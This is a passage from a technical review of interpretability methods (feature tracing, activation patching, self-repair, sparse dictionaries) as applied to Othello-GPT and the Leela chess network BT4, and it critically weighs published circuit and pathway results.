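Tracing shows how the activation of 1.5 was produced. The contribution of 2 is correct as part of that account, but it can't predict what would happen without the feature, because an activation of 1.5 can't fall by 2. Direct patching shows how the MLP would respond if only this input were removed. Causal patching shows what would happen if the feature were removed and the rest of the network adjusted. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call these last two quantities the direct effect and the total effect.

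A researcher needs the total effect to find out which moves the model would predict without a feature. The direct effect is better for drawing a single edge in a circuit, because the total effect also includes every other route between the two features.

According to He and colleagues, tracing and direct patching should in theory give the same result in attention layers, because the path is linear once the attention pattern is fixed. If removing a feature made a head attend to a different move, only causal patching would show it.

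### Unfamiliar activations and computing cost

The better argument for tracing is that it uses only activations the model actually produced. Ablation can create activations that no input would produce, and Rushing and Nanda (2024) warn in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that models may respond to these erratically because they weren't trained to handle such changes. If a researcher deletes the feature "d-2 is mine" after White has played there, the model has a record of the move but no disc on the square, which can't happen in a real game.

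Still, a model can respond meaningfully to an impossible state. When Nanda et al. erased discs from Othello-GPT's internal board, its predictions matched the edited board almost perfectly. Researchers can also ablate less drastically, such as by replacing a feature's activation with its average instead of zero. He et al. expect this choice to matter little, because a sparse feature's average is close to zero. That seems doubtful for their own dictionaries, whose features are not very sparse.

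The argument from cost is weaker. He and colleagues compare the cost of finding what each of n upstream features contributes to one downstream feature:

| Method | Cost | Unfamiliar activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patching | On the order of n runs of the whole model | Yes |
| Direct patching | On the order of n runs of one module | Yes |
| Tracing | On the order of n runs of one module | No |

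By this count, tracing takes less computation than causal patching but no less than direct patching. The table understates how much computation tracing saves, because once the gates are fixed, a researcher can combine the neurons' weights into one vector and take its dot product with each upstream feature's direction, which takes far less work than n runs of the module. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) use a similar shortcut in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for finding feature circuits. With transcoders and frozen nonlinearities, one backward pass gives the exact direct effects of all earlier features on a target.

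The table also makes causal patching look somewhat less efficient than it is. One run without a given feature shows the change in every downstream feature, so n runs are enough to measure all the total effects in a graph of n features. The number of runs grows with the square of n only if the researcher isolates each connection.

For Othello, the difference in compute hardly matters in practice, because running such a small model once for each of the 1,000 or so active features takes little compute. Saving compute is a much better reason to prefer tracing in large language models. He et al. don't claim that their method is clearly superior, and recommend it as an efficient alternative to ablating features.

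### How often tracing and direct patching agree

He et al. tested whether ADC picks out the same upstream features as direct patching. From each of 10 sequences, they took the three most active features in each of the six MLP layers, 180 in all. For each feature, they listed the five most important upstream features according to each method. The two lists had an average intersection over union (the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either) of 0.68.

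Two lists of five features that share four contain six different features between them, which gives 4/6, or 0.67. The average is about what we would see if the methods typically disagreed on one feature in five. It could also come from a wider spread, such as perfect agreement for 44% of the features and three shared contributors for the rest.

This is far more agreement than chance would produce with about 1,000 candidates. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since swapping one redundant feature for another wouldn't change the explanation. But the test used only the most active features and ignored the size of each contribution. The two methods can also agree because they miss the same things, as they do for an OR gate with both inputs present.

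The main limitation is that direct patching is itself local. The test shows that, within one layer, fixing the neurons' gates usually gives much the same list of features as letting them respond, but not that removing those features would change a later layer or a predicted move.

### When later layers make up for the loss

Causal patching may not settle that question, because networks often compensate for the damage, an effect called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

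Leaving out dropout, as He and colleagues did, doesn't rule out self-repair, because McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single attention heads in several families of language models. They ablated a head and subtracted the change in its direct effect from the change in the correct answer's score. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head.

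Some of this compensation comes from LayerNorm, which rescales the stream. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and what remains gets larger. Suppose the correct answer has a score of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. If ablation raises the scaling by 2%, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, and the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that LayerNorm can make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They suggest that some other cases of self-repair may also be side effects of unfamiliar activations.

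Patching can make an important part look unimportant. Rushing and Nanda think this often does limited harm when the aim is only to decide which parts belong in a circuit. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, and repair is usually incomplete, so the most important parts still stand out. Patching is more likely to misclassify borderline parts.

Self-repair doesn't distort a traced contribution, because tracing leaves the network intact, but it affects what we can conclude from that contribution. Two toy models from McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem. In both, the output is y = x + f, where f is a later component that depends on x.

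In the first model, f = −x, so the later component erases whatever x adds. In the second, f is 0 when x has its normal value, but supplies that value if x is missing. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both models. Tracing finds a contribution from x in both, and in the first it also finds an equal negative contribution from f. Tracing f back to x then shows that the two cancel. In the second model, the trace correctly identifies x as the source of y, but it can't reveal that f would replace x if x were missing, because f is inactive during the ordinary run.

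The compensation that Nanda saw in Othello-GPT's last MLP layer looks like the first pattern. Other evidence suggests that the model keeps several copies of the same information. Li and colleagues expected that editing the board at one layer would rarely work, because later layers could still read unedited board information from earlier moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer had some of the intended effect, but less than editing several. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers.

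Spare copies aren't quite the same as self-repair, since no component has to change what it does. They have the same consequence for ablation, though. Removing one of L2A474's many similar contributors might change little even if the traced account of where the information came from is right. (In chess, Lin and colleagues found that ablating any one of several similar features had only a weak effect on the move.)

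### Tracing first and perturbing afterwards

Researchers who study circuits in language models now often use tracing to find a few promising connections among thousands, then change the features involved and check the result in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats a graph in which a "Texas" feature leads to the answer "Austin" as a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it.

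Ameisen and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the others remained mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This confirmed that the paths were largely separate. When they suppressed the features for the 9 instead, the model answered 91. Doubling the remaining digit would explain the 8 in the first answer (9 + 9 = 18) but not the 1 in the second (6 + 6 = 12). The graph predicted which part of the answer would change but not what it would change to.

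They also tested the graphs more systematically, on 20 prompts for their 18-layer model. They ablated every feature in each graph and compared the effect on each downstream feature with the total influence that the graph assigned to that pair over all paths. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs identically. This is good evidence that strong connections in a graph tend to be strong in the model. The correlation isn't a success rate, and it doesn't test whether a feature raises or lowers another, because both measures ignore the sign.

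The method may also nearly guarantee some of the agreement. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention patterns frozen, their interventions are nearly certain to confirm a direct edge, because changing the upstream activation changes the downstream feature's input by a known amount. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, so the real test is whether C weakens too.

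In another experiment, Ameisen and colleagues measured how accurate predictions remain over such longer chains. They made the same change in the original model and in the replacement model that the graph describes, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. A graph therefore predicts a feature's effects a few layers later more reliably than its effects at the end of the network.

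The tests of individual circuits were more successful but also more lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a group of related features together and reported the layer range that gave the largest effect. They often reversed the features' activations instead of setting them to zero, and in one case a visible effect required multiplying them by −5. Self-repair or features missing from the graph could explain why smaller changes weren't enough. Freezing attention patterns prevents one kind of repair, since heads can't start reading from other tokens, so the results don't show how the model would behave if it could adjust freely.

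A graph can be internally consistent and still wrongly predict how the original model behaves, so *DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar test to an image-generating transformer. Its graphs predicted the effects of ablation about as well as Ameisen and colleagues' graphs did, although the two tests weren't identical and the 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies.

The Othello circuits contain a chain suited to this kind of test: He and colleagues traced L2A474 back to L1M379, and L1M379 back to L0A629. If the circuit is right, removing L0A629 at move 8 should weaken L1M379 and therefore L2A474. Testing the link from L0A629 to L1M379 would be more informative here than in a transcoder graph, because the original neurons' gates can change, so the ADC share may turn out to be wrong. To test the link from L1M379 to L2A474, a researcher could repeat the ablation while holding L1M379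 at its original value. If L2A474 still weakened just as much, L1M379 would not be what carried the effect.

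## Feature pathways in a chess network

Lin and colleagues use ablation to build circuits in BT4, a chess network from the Leela Chess Zero project. The Othello circuits have not yet been tested this way. BT4 has 15 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of width 1,024. Each square's token can attend to all 64 squares, whereas a move in Othello-GPT can attend only to itself and earlier moves.

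BT4 scores each move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves (the source) and the square it lands on (the target). Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible continuations, but Lin and colleagues use the network alone. It solved 99.6% of their mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of their mate-in-five puzzles. It also won all five games against a player rated above 2100, a strong amateur level.

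### Features on squares

Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP layer and a Lorsa for each attention layer, using 800 million squares from games on the chess website Lichess. Each transcoder or Lorsa has 16,384 features and keeps only the 30 most active on each square. That makes about 490,000 features in the whole network, and 57,600 activations for a single position. In the paper's notation, Lorsa.7.14502@h7 is feature 14502 of the Lorsa in layer 7, active on h7. (Layers count from 0.)

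In every layer, the average reconstruction error is below 30% of the average length of the layer's output, and the features explain more than 60% of the output's variance. The explained variance is lower for Lorsas in the middle layers. A reconstruction could have an error of only 30% and still miss 40% of the variance, because explained variance ignores any part of the output that is the same in every position. That makes explained variance the more relevant figure here, since a constant can't explain why BT4 prefers different moves in different positions.

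Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features and neurons from 1 to 5 in a blind comparison. Activation consistency, meaning how well a unit's activations fit a single pattern, averaged 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for Lorsa features and 2.05 for neurons. Pattern complexity averaged 2.25, 2.54 and 1.45, respectively. The comparison may have disadvantaged Lorsa features because the players saw where each one was active but not which squares it had read from.

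Lin and colleagues also wrote rules to check some of their labels automatically. In the table, precision is the share of a feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares where the feature is active. A feature counts as active only when its activation is above 10% of its maximum.

| Feature | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, layer 0, 5593 | Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
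| Lorsa, layer 8, 9586 | Squares that one's own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Lorsa, layer 0, 7083 | Squares that an opposing rook covers along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Transcoder, layer 14, 1214 | Target of the predicted move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Transcoder, layer 14, 120 | Source of the predicted move | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Transcoder, layer 13, 7425 | Square where one's own queen or rook gives mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |

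The paper attributes low recall to feature splitting, in which several narrower features each cover part of what the label describes. This is plausible for the source-square feature. The label is usually right when the feature is active, but the feature is active for less than 2% of source squares, so the label must omit whatever condition restricts the feature to those squares.

Precision matters more for reading a circuit, and it is lowest for tactical features. The rule for the last feature in the table tests only for check, a looser condition than mate, yet more than a third of the squares where the feature is active fail it. (The printed rule for the rook feature mentions a knight, presumably by mistake.) The paper presents these features as examples, so the table doesn't show what fraction of all features would pass such a test.

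### How a pathway is built

Lin and colleagues build a separate graph, which they call a reasoning pathway, for each candidate move in a position. They find the edges by steering features and rerunning the model, so the method is a form of activation patching.

They first run BT4 on the position and record the active features. They then steer each feature by changing how much of it is in the residual stream:

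steered stream = stream + α × (activation) × (feature's direction)

Setting α = −1 removes the feature. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the feature's effect on the move is the resulting change in the move's probability. The researchers keep the features with the largest effects as the nodes of the graph, using 200 in their main example.

For the edges, they remove one of these features and measure the change in each later one:

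effect of i on j = (activation of j after removing i − activation of j before) / (activation of j before)

If removing an earlier feature i lowers the activation of a later feature j from 2.0 to 1.5, the effect is −25%. They keep only edges where the change is more than 10% of the later feature's activation, then group features with related meanings so that the graph is small enough to read. They mostly apply the method to moves with a probability above 25%, because the results for less likely moves are noisier.

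Choosing the nodes takes the most computation. Steering every active feature on every square separately requires up to 57,600 partial reruns per position, while patch-free tracing requires a single run. Finding the edges then takes only 200 more partial reruns.

The edges describe what the original network does. Its own attention heads and neurons process the change to a feature, so an inaccurate transcoder can't create a false effect on the move, although it can lead researchers to mislabel the direction responsible. But each edge measures a total effect, so the effect of A on C could pass entirely through B or through features that the graph leaves out. For the same reason, the edges into a feature don't add up to its activation.

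The choice of α = −1 seems to matter little. Lin and colleagues varied α from −2 to 2 for ten random features in each of 100 positions, and the probability of the top move changed almost linearly with α (mean absolute correlation 0.96). They varied one feature at a time, so the test doesn't show that the effects of several features add up.

### Why this network may need interventions

Three people worked on both this paper and the 2024 Othello study that proposed patch-free tracing. The one reason the paper gives for removing features instead of tracing is that removal captures self-repair, which tracing can't show. The other likely reasons are inferences from BT4's architecture.

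One is the position of LayerNorm. In the Othello model, each layer normalises its own copy of the stream and leaves the stream itself as a plain sum. BT4 normalises the stream after every addition:

x(next) = LayerNorm(x + layer output)

*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the same arrangement in an older Leela network, which also multiplies the stream by about 2.34 before each addition. BT4 has two normalisations per layer, so a feature from layer 1 passes through nearly 30 of them before it reaches the output. Researchers could make the path linear again by holding all the standard deviations fixed. But each one they fix removes another way in which a feature can affect the result, so the calculated contributions could differ more from the real effects than they do in Othello.

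Attention poses a second problem because BT4 adds a bias from a module called Smolgen to its attention scores. *Chessformer* describes a module of this type that compresses the whole board into a short list of numbers and uses it to generate a bias for every pair of squares. In the chess model Maia-3, the biases for a given square were similar from one position to another (average correlation 0.77) but almost uncorrelated between squares in the same position (0.005). The ordinary query-key scores showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.23 between positions and 0.82 between squares.

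The bias therefore seems to supply much of the geometry, such as which squares are a rook's move away, while the query-key scores pick out important pieces. Splitting BT4's query-key scores into pairs of features, as He and colleagues did for Othello, would leave out the bias, which probably explains much of why a bishop's square sends information along a diagonal.

Reconstruction errors could also make tracing less useful. Where a Lorsa misses a third of the variance in an attention layer's output, a patch-free trace would often end at the reconstruction error.

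The same group, OpenMOSS, hasn't abandoned patch-free tracing elsewhere. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) credit the group with the method behind the Qwen3-1.7B graphs mentioned earlier. (This Lin is not the first author of the chess paper.) This fits the idea that the team used interventions on BT4 more because of the chess architecture than because of a general change of mind.

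### A mate in one

In the paper's main example, White can checkmate immediately with Qxh7+, in which the queen on h3 captures the pawn on h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for fxg7+, a pawn capture that gives check, and 26.1% for Qxd7, another queen capture.

Qxh7+ is mate partly because White's bishop on d3 guards h7, so the black king can't take the queen. Black's rook on f7 can't take it either, because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. Lin and colleagues found features for both facts in the pathway and intervened on those features. They also investigated why a white pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, influences the network's choice of move so strongly.

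| Intervention | Move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask attention from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | Qxh7+ | 28.75% | 23.35% |
| Steer the same three features with α = −2 | Qxh7+ | 28.75% | 0.7% |
| Copy the rook-coverage feature from g7 to h7 | Qxh7+ | 28.75% | 9.32% |
| Remove the g2 pawn from the board | Qxh7+ | 28.8% | 91.7% |
| Ablate the "own pawn" feature on g2 | Qxh7+ | 28.8% | 90.6% |
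| Steer the queen-exchange feature on h3 with α = −2 | Qxh7+ | 28.75% | 32.37% |
| Copy a check-threat feature from g2 to g7 | fxg7+ | 35.78% | 32.58% |

Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the bishop's control of h7 from d3. They write in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97 (random features average 0.17). Lin and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition, in which several layers share one function. Masking just the d3-to-h7 attention entry in each feature sharply reduced all three activations but lowered the probability of the mate by only 5.4 points.

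The fall to 0.7% is larger but harder to interpret. With α = −2, the researchers subtract twice as much of each feature as the network wrote, which leaves the negative of the feature in the stream. If effects were linear and added up, this should have lowered the probability by roughly 11 points, twice the effect of masking, but it lowered it by 28. The result shows that BT4 is very sensitive to this direction, but not that the three features supply nearly all the support for the move. The probability of Qxh7+ with the bishop removed from the board would be a useful comparison.

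The rook experiment tests a more specific prediction, that copying the rook-coverage feature's activation from g7 to h7 should make the network respond as if the rook guarded h7. The feature is normally active on g7, the last square the rook reaches, and inactive on h7. After the copy, the probability of Qxh7+ fell by two thirds. Several later features on h7 also changed as expected. The features for the knight blocking the rook and for a queen attack supported along a diagonal went to zero, and the feature for a mating square fell by 31.5%.

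Some of these complete drops may exaggerate the change, because only the 30 largest activations on a square are kept, and a feature that slips from 30th to 31st is set to zero. Copying an unrelated feature to h7 at the same strength would help show how much of the effect depends on this feature's meaning.

Ablating the own-pawn feature produces by far the largest change, and this result is the best supported. The effect is almost the same as that of removing the real pawn, which is good evidence that the feature represents most of the information BT4 uses about the pawn. The effect is odd, because Qxh7+ is mate with or without the pawn.

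Lin and colleagues attribute this to "defensive fixation", in which BT4 overrates its defensive position and becomes less sensitive to an immediate win when the pawn is in place. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and ablating the pawn's feature lowers a queen-exchange feature on that square by 37%. The ablation also shifts a feature for checks by an opposing rook or queen from g2 to g7. But changing these two features directly moved the probabilities by only 3 or 4 points, compared with 62 points for the pawn feature. Most of the pathway from the pawn to the move remains unexplained.

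Ablating the pawn feature raised the score of Qxh7+ before the softmax by about 1.5, but lowered those of fxg7+ and Qxd7 by about 3.1 and 4.2. So the mate's probability rose largely because the scores of the other two moves fell, which makes sense if those moves rely on the pawn to protect the queen or the king. If all three moves win, spreading probability over them isn't necessarily a blind spot either. An engine's evaluation of the other two moves would help to distinguish a blind spot from these alternatives.

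The paper describes four more pathways but doesn't test them with comparable interventions. In the hardest position, BT4 gives 42.7% to the knight sacrifice Ne5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. The pathway includes features for opening a file for a rook and for a later queen attack on f7. These are sensible reasons for the move, but without interventions we can't tell how much each feature contributed.

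### How separate the pathways are

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of BT4's two most likely moves over many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and measured the overlap between the two sets as intersection over union. Positions are "confident" if the two moves' probabilities differ by at least 80 percentage points and "confused" if they differ by at most 20.

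| Positions | Mean overlap | Approximate number of shared features |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The paper also measures path cohesion, the average effect of removing a feature on later features in the same pathway, and path coupling, the average effect on features in the other move's pathway. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Cohesion was also higher than coupling in the other groups. The paper concludes that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

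From these numbers, different moves appear to depend on largely different features, but the way the researchers select features may contribute to this. The probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so a feature that raises the probability of one leading move tends to lower that of its rival. It is unclear from the paper whether the selection favours features that raise a move's probability. If it does, such a feature would be selected for one move and not the other, even if the same computation affects both. Ranking features by their effect on the scores before the softmax would avoid this problem.

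The comparison is also least reliable in the confident positions. The second move in these positions has a probability of at most 10%, far below the 25% that the authors prefer for their pathways, so some of the features chosen for it may be noise, which would reduce the overlap.

High cohesion may result from where features are on the board. Features that influence the same move are often on the same squares, where they can affect one another directly through the residual stream, while features that influence different moves are often on different squares and can interact only through attention. Comparing pairs of features the same distance apart on the board would show whether supporting the same move makes them interact more.

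Even completely separate pathways wouldn't show that BT4 compares continuations as a player does. It could score each move using a separate set of local patterns, with the scores compared only in the softmax.

The influential features gather on the move's two squares in later layers. Across 1,000 positions, the share of the total effect that comes from these squares rises with depth and approaches 100% in layer 14. The gradual rise in earlier layers is more informative than the layer 14 result, which is almost inevitable because the output is designed so that the move's score depends only on these two squares.

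Sandmann and colleagues read off the moves that the older Leela network would choose after each layer. Playing strength rose slowly to a rating of 1121 after layer 11, then faster, to 1361, 1731 and 2264 over the last three layers. Sometimes the network would choose the right solution to a puzzle after an early layer but not after a later one. A pathway selected by effects on the final probability could easily miss the features behind the earlier solution.

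### Look-ahead in an older network

Researchers had already found evidence in individual attention heads that Leela uses information about future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied an older Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, using 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives mate on h4. The researchers asked whether the network uses information about the rook move, the third in the sequence, when it chooses the first.

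They replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. At layer 10, doing this on the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. (The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) Excluding the first move's target and the altered square, the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55.

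One head, L12H12, often carried information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues set only that one of the head's 4,096 attention entries to zero, which lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. They also identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. In each of the longer puzzles, they took the heads for the type of piece that would make the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's target. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

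A probe predicted the third move's target with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. But all these results apply to puzzles chosen to be difficult, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the network's algorithm or to have shown that it compares several lines of play.

Lin and colleagues analyse the same knight sacrifice in BT4. The pathway for the knight move contains a group of rook-attack features on h4, a Lorsa feature in layer 14 that brings their information back to g6, and features for the pawn on h7 that guards g6. The features show what kind of threat is on h4, a detail that a single head can't provide. But the head-level evidence for look-ahead is stronger, since it comes from interventions on thousands of puzzles.

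*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the head-level work to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as in a sacrifice, and particularly when mate followed. The same patterns of squares had similar effects at different points in the sequence, which suggests a mechanism that isn't tied to one future move.

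Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disrupting the third move's target in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This suggests, more directly than path overlap does, that the network uses information about two lines at once. Where both lines had the pattern that L12H12 responds to, the head seemed to carry information back within each line but not between them, which fits the low coupling in BT4. Cruz cannot rule out that these results come from sophisticated pattern matching instead of planning.

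### Features in the Maia models

The cross-layer transcoder in *Chessformer* covers only layers 3 and 4 of Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. Many of the transcoder's features correspond to tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and are most active on the squares involved. The paper shows the first 20 features from each layer rather than only the clearest examples. Some are hard to interpret from the whole board but become clear once the reader knows which square activated them.

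The transcoder has a reconstruction error of only 1.6%, but its sparsity is 0.90. If that means a tenth of its features are active at a time, hundreds are active on each square, compared with 30 in each of BT4's transcoders. That would make the small error less surprising and a circuit of these features harder to interpret.

The paper reports features but no traced circuits. It doesn't show which earlier features activate a fork feature or how much that feature changes the predicted move. The transcoder's weights could at most connect features in layer 3 to those in layer 4.

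Steering experiments on the earlier Maia-2 show how to test features over many positions without tracing a circuit. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to imitate a weak player but finds the best move when set to imitate a strong one. At the lowest skill setting, amplifying features for the relevant chess concept raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. A similar random-feature control would make the interventions on Qxh7+ more convincing.

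### The claim to be first

In 2024, He and colleagues used dictionaries for the outputs of both the attention and MLP layers in their Othello model, and traced features through both. OpenMOSS's *Language-Model-SAEs* (2024), the group's software library, lists that study as its first attempt at circuit analysis with sparse autoencoders. Lin and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to decompose both the MLP and attention modules of a transformer with sparse dictionary learning, which is wrong if taken literally, given the Othello study.

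BT4 may well be the first transformer with a published sparse replacement for every attention and MLP layer, although the graphs for Qwen3-1.7B appeared in the same month. The Othello dictionaries covered only the layers' outputs, whereas transcoders and Lorsas replace the layers themselves. Ge and colleagues had used transcoders for GPT-2's MLP layers but kept its ordinary attention heads, and Ameisen and colleagues also replaced only the MLPs.

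## How much of the computation the features cover

BT4 now has a sparse replacement for every attention and MLP layer, but its features may not explain everything it does. Dictionaries can be complete in three senses. They can reconstruct the activations closely enough that the network's predictions hardly change. Their features can be explainable, meaning that people can say on which boards each one is active. And the traced connections can account for a move's score all the way back to the input.

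Features can cover the computation in one sense but not in another. A dictionary can reconstruct every activation from features that nobody understands. Traced contributions can add up exactly to a move's score even if none of the features has a label, and a readable circuit of well-labelled features may account for only a small part of that score.

### What the rules determine

In Othello, researchers at least know what a complete account has to predict. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define a family of Othello-like games by a starting board B₀, an update rule U and a validation rule V. U turns a move and a board into the next board, and V turns a board into the set of legal moves. After the moves m₁, …, m_k, the correct answer is

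V(U(m_k, … U(m₂, U(m₁, B₀)) … ))

This determines the output for every game but not the steps that lead to it. A network doesn't have to compute any of the boards in between, and it can apply V in more than one way. The usual form of the legality condition checks every possible line separately. An equivalent method starts from the far end of the line. Let R_d(q) be true if square q holds one of the player's own discs, or if it holds an opponent's disc and R_d(q + d) is true. A move at q is then legal in direction d if

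E(q) AND T(q + d) AND R_d(q + 2d)

where E and T stand for "empty" and "theirs", as before. Both methods give the same verdict on every board, so a researcher can't tell from the predicted moves which one a network uses. Their circuits would look quite different, though. The first method needs a unit for "A1 empty, A2 theirs, A3 mine". The second needs units for R that several squares share. For example, the value of R at A5, looking along the column away from A1, would help to decide whether A3, A2 and A1 are legal.

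Even so, the number of lines is a useful measure, because a complete account has to handle all of them correctly. A corner of the 8×8 board has 18 lines that can make it legal, since a line can run in three directions and contain one to six of the opponent's discs. Of the 1,036 lines on the whole board, 76 start on one of the four centre squares, where nobody can play. That leaves 960 for the 60 playable squares, with 15 to 18 for each. On a 6×6 board, a corner has 12 lines, and the 32 playable squares have 316 in total. The same lines also determine which discs a move flips, so a network needs them to work out the current board as well as the next legal moves.

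It's less clear how much of the board a network should represent. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained an Othello model and found that linear probes were more accurate on squares that affect the next legal moves than on squares that don't. The gap grew in deeper layers.

The model still learned something about the irrelevant squares, and Rofin and colleagues explain why by splitting the training signal into three parts. The first comes from predicting the next move and had no detectable effect for irrelevant squares. The other two helped the model represent them. One comes from predicting later moves, which can use the current activations through attention and may depend on those squares. The other arises because the same weights process every move, so what the model learns where a square matters carries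 over to where it doesn't. A dictionary that omits some squares in a late layer could therefore be describing the network correctly.

Chess has no comparable standard, because its rules don't determine the best move. A complete account of BT4 would also have to explain its odd move probabilities, such as only 28.8% for the mate Qxh7+.

### The circuits found so far

The known Othello circuits cover very few of the 960 patterns. The flip of c-3 that He and colleagues traced uses one pattern, the diagonal from b-4 to d-2. Their circuit for L2A474 covers six squares at one move, and their attention example explains one score between two moves. They list features for legal moves but present no circuit that leads from the moves to such a feature. The tree for A1 reaches the embeddings but shows only two of that corner's 12 patterns.

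Individual neurons add a few more patterns. *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes a layer 5 neuron that, according to its weights, detects that F2 is empty, F3 is theirs and F4 is mine, and raises the score for F2. The same post notes that earlier work had focused on the end of the computation, where the model turns the board state it has already computed into legal moves.

| Work | Activations rebuilt | Features explained | Connections traced |
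|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 8×8 Othello | Almost perfectly | All types known from probing, without a count | A few local circuits on chosen inputs |
| Tree for A1, 6×6 Othello | At least 94% of the loss recovered by each dictionary | Those in the tree | Two of 12 line patterns, from weights alone |
| Zhang, 6×6 Othello | Accuracy within 0.33 percentage points | From 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last (transcoders, strict test) | None |
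| Lin and colleagues, chess | More than 60% of the variance in each layer | A rated sample and some rule-based checks | Five pathways, one with detailed interventions |

In their introduction, He et al. write that their results reveal a large part of the model's information flow. Later they say that they present only representative cases with clean structures, a description that fits the evidence much better.

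Each residual stream has about 1,000 active features, so a complete account of a 60-move game would have to cover roughly 60,000 activations. Even for L2A474, most of the activation comes from contributors outside the published circuit. Grouping these contributors by meaning and adding up their shares would show how much the circuit leaves out. He et al. list finding such families of features as future work.

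### Whether dictionaries recover the board

The claim by He and colleagues that their dictionaries found every type of probed feature seems to conflict with a result from the same year. Another independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on an 8×8 Othello model and found that only 9 of its 1,024 features were good classifiers for the state of a square, although linear probes found 180.

A feature counted as good if its AUROC was above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that the feature is more active on a random board where the property holds than on a random one where it doesn't. All nine features detected empty squares, the easiest case because flips don't affect whether a square is empty. None indicated whose disc was on a square.

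The set-up may have contributed to the low count. The model's predictions had a 5% error rate, compared with 0.01% for the original Othello-GPT, and even the probes misclassified 10% of squares. The autoencoder also had to encode and decode with the same weights. Using separate weights and earlier layers raised the count to 33 of 180, still less than a fifth. Another group trained autoencoders of several sizes on layer 6 of the original Othello-GPT and reported very similar results, so the weak model can't fully explain the low count.

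The two claims are compatible, because He et al. count types of features. One feature for "f-1 is theirs" is enough to show that the dictionary contains features of that type, even if it has none for the other 63 squares. Their labels also describe only the boards on which a feature is most active. A feature that is active only when f-1 is theirs, but inactive on most of the boards where this is true, would get the label but be a poor classifier.

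Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, provide the best evidence on what is going on. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on the original Othello-GPT, and as many on a chess model, and scored them in two ways. Both scores use F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

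The coverage score takes the single feature that best classifies each property, such as "D4 is mine", and averages these features' F1 scores. Board reconstruction can use several features for each property. It collects all the features that indicate a property with a precision of at least 95%, then predicts that the property holds whenever any of them is active.

| Othello | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
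|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.27 | 0.08 |
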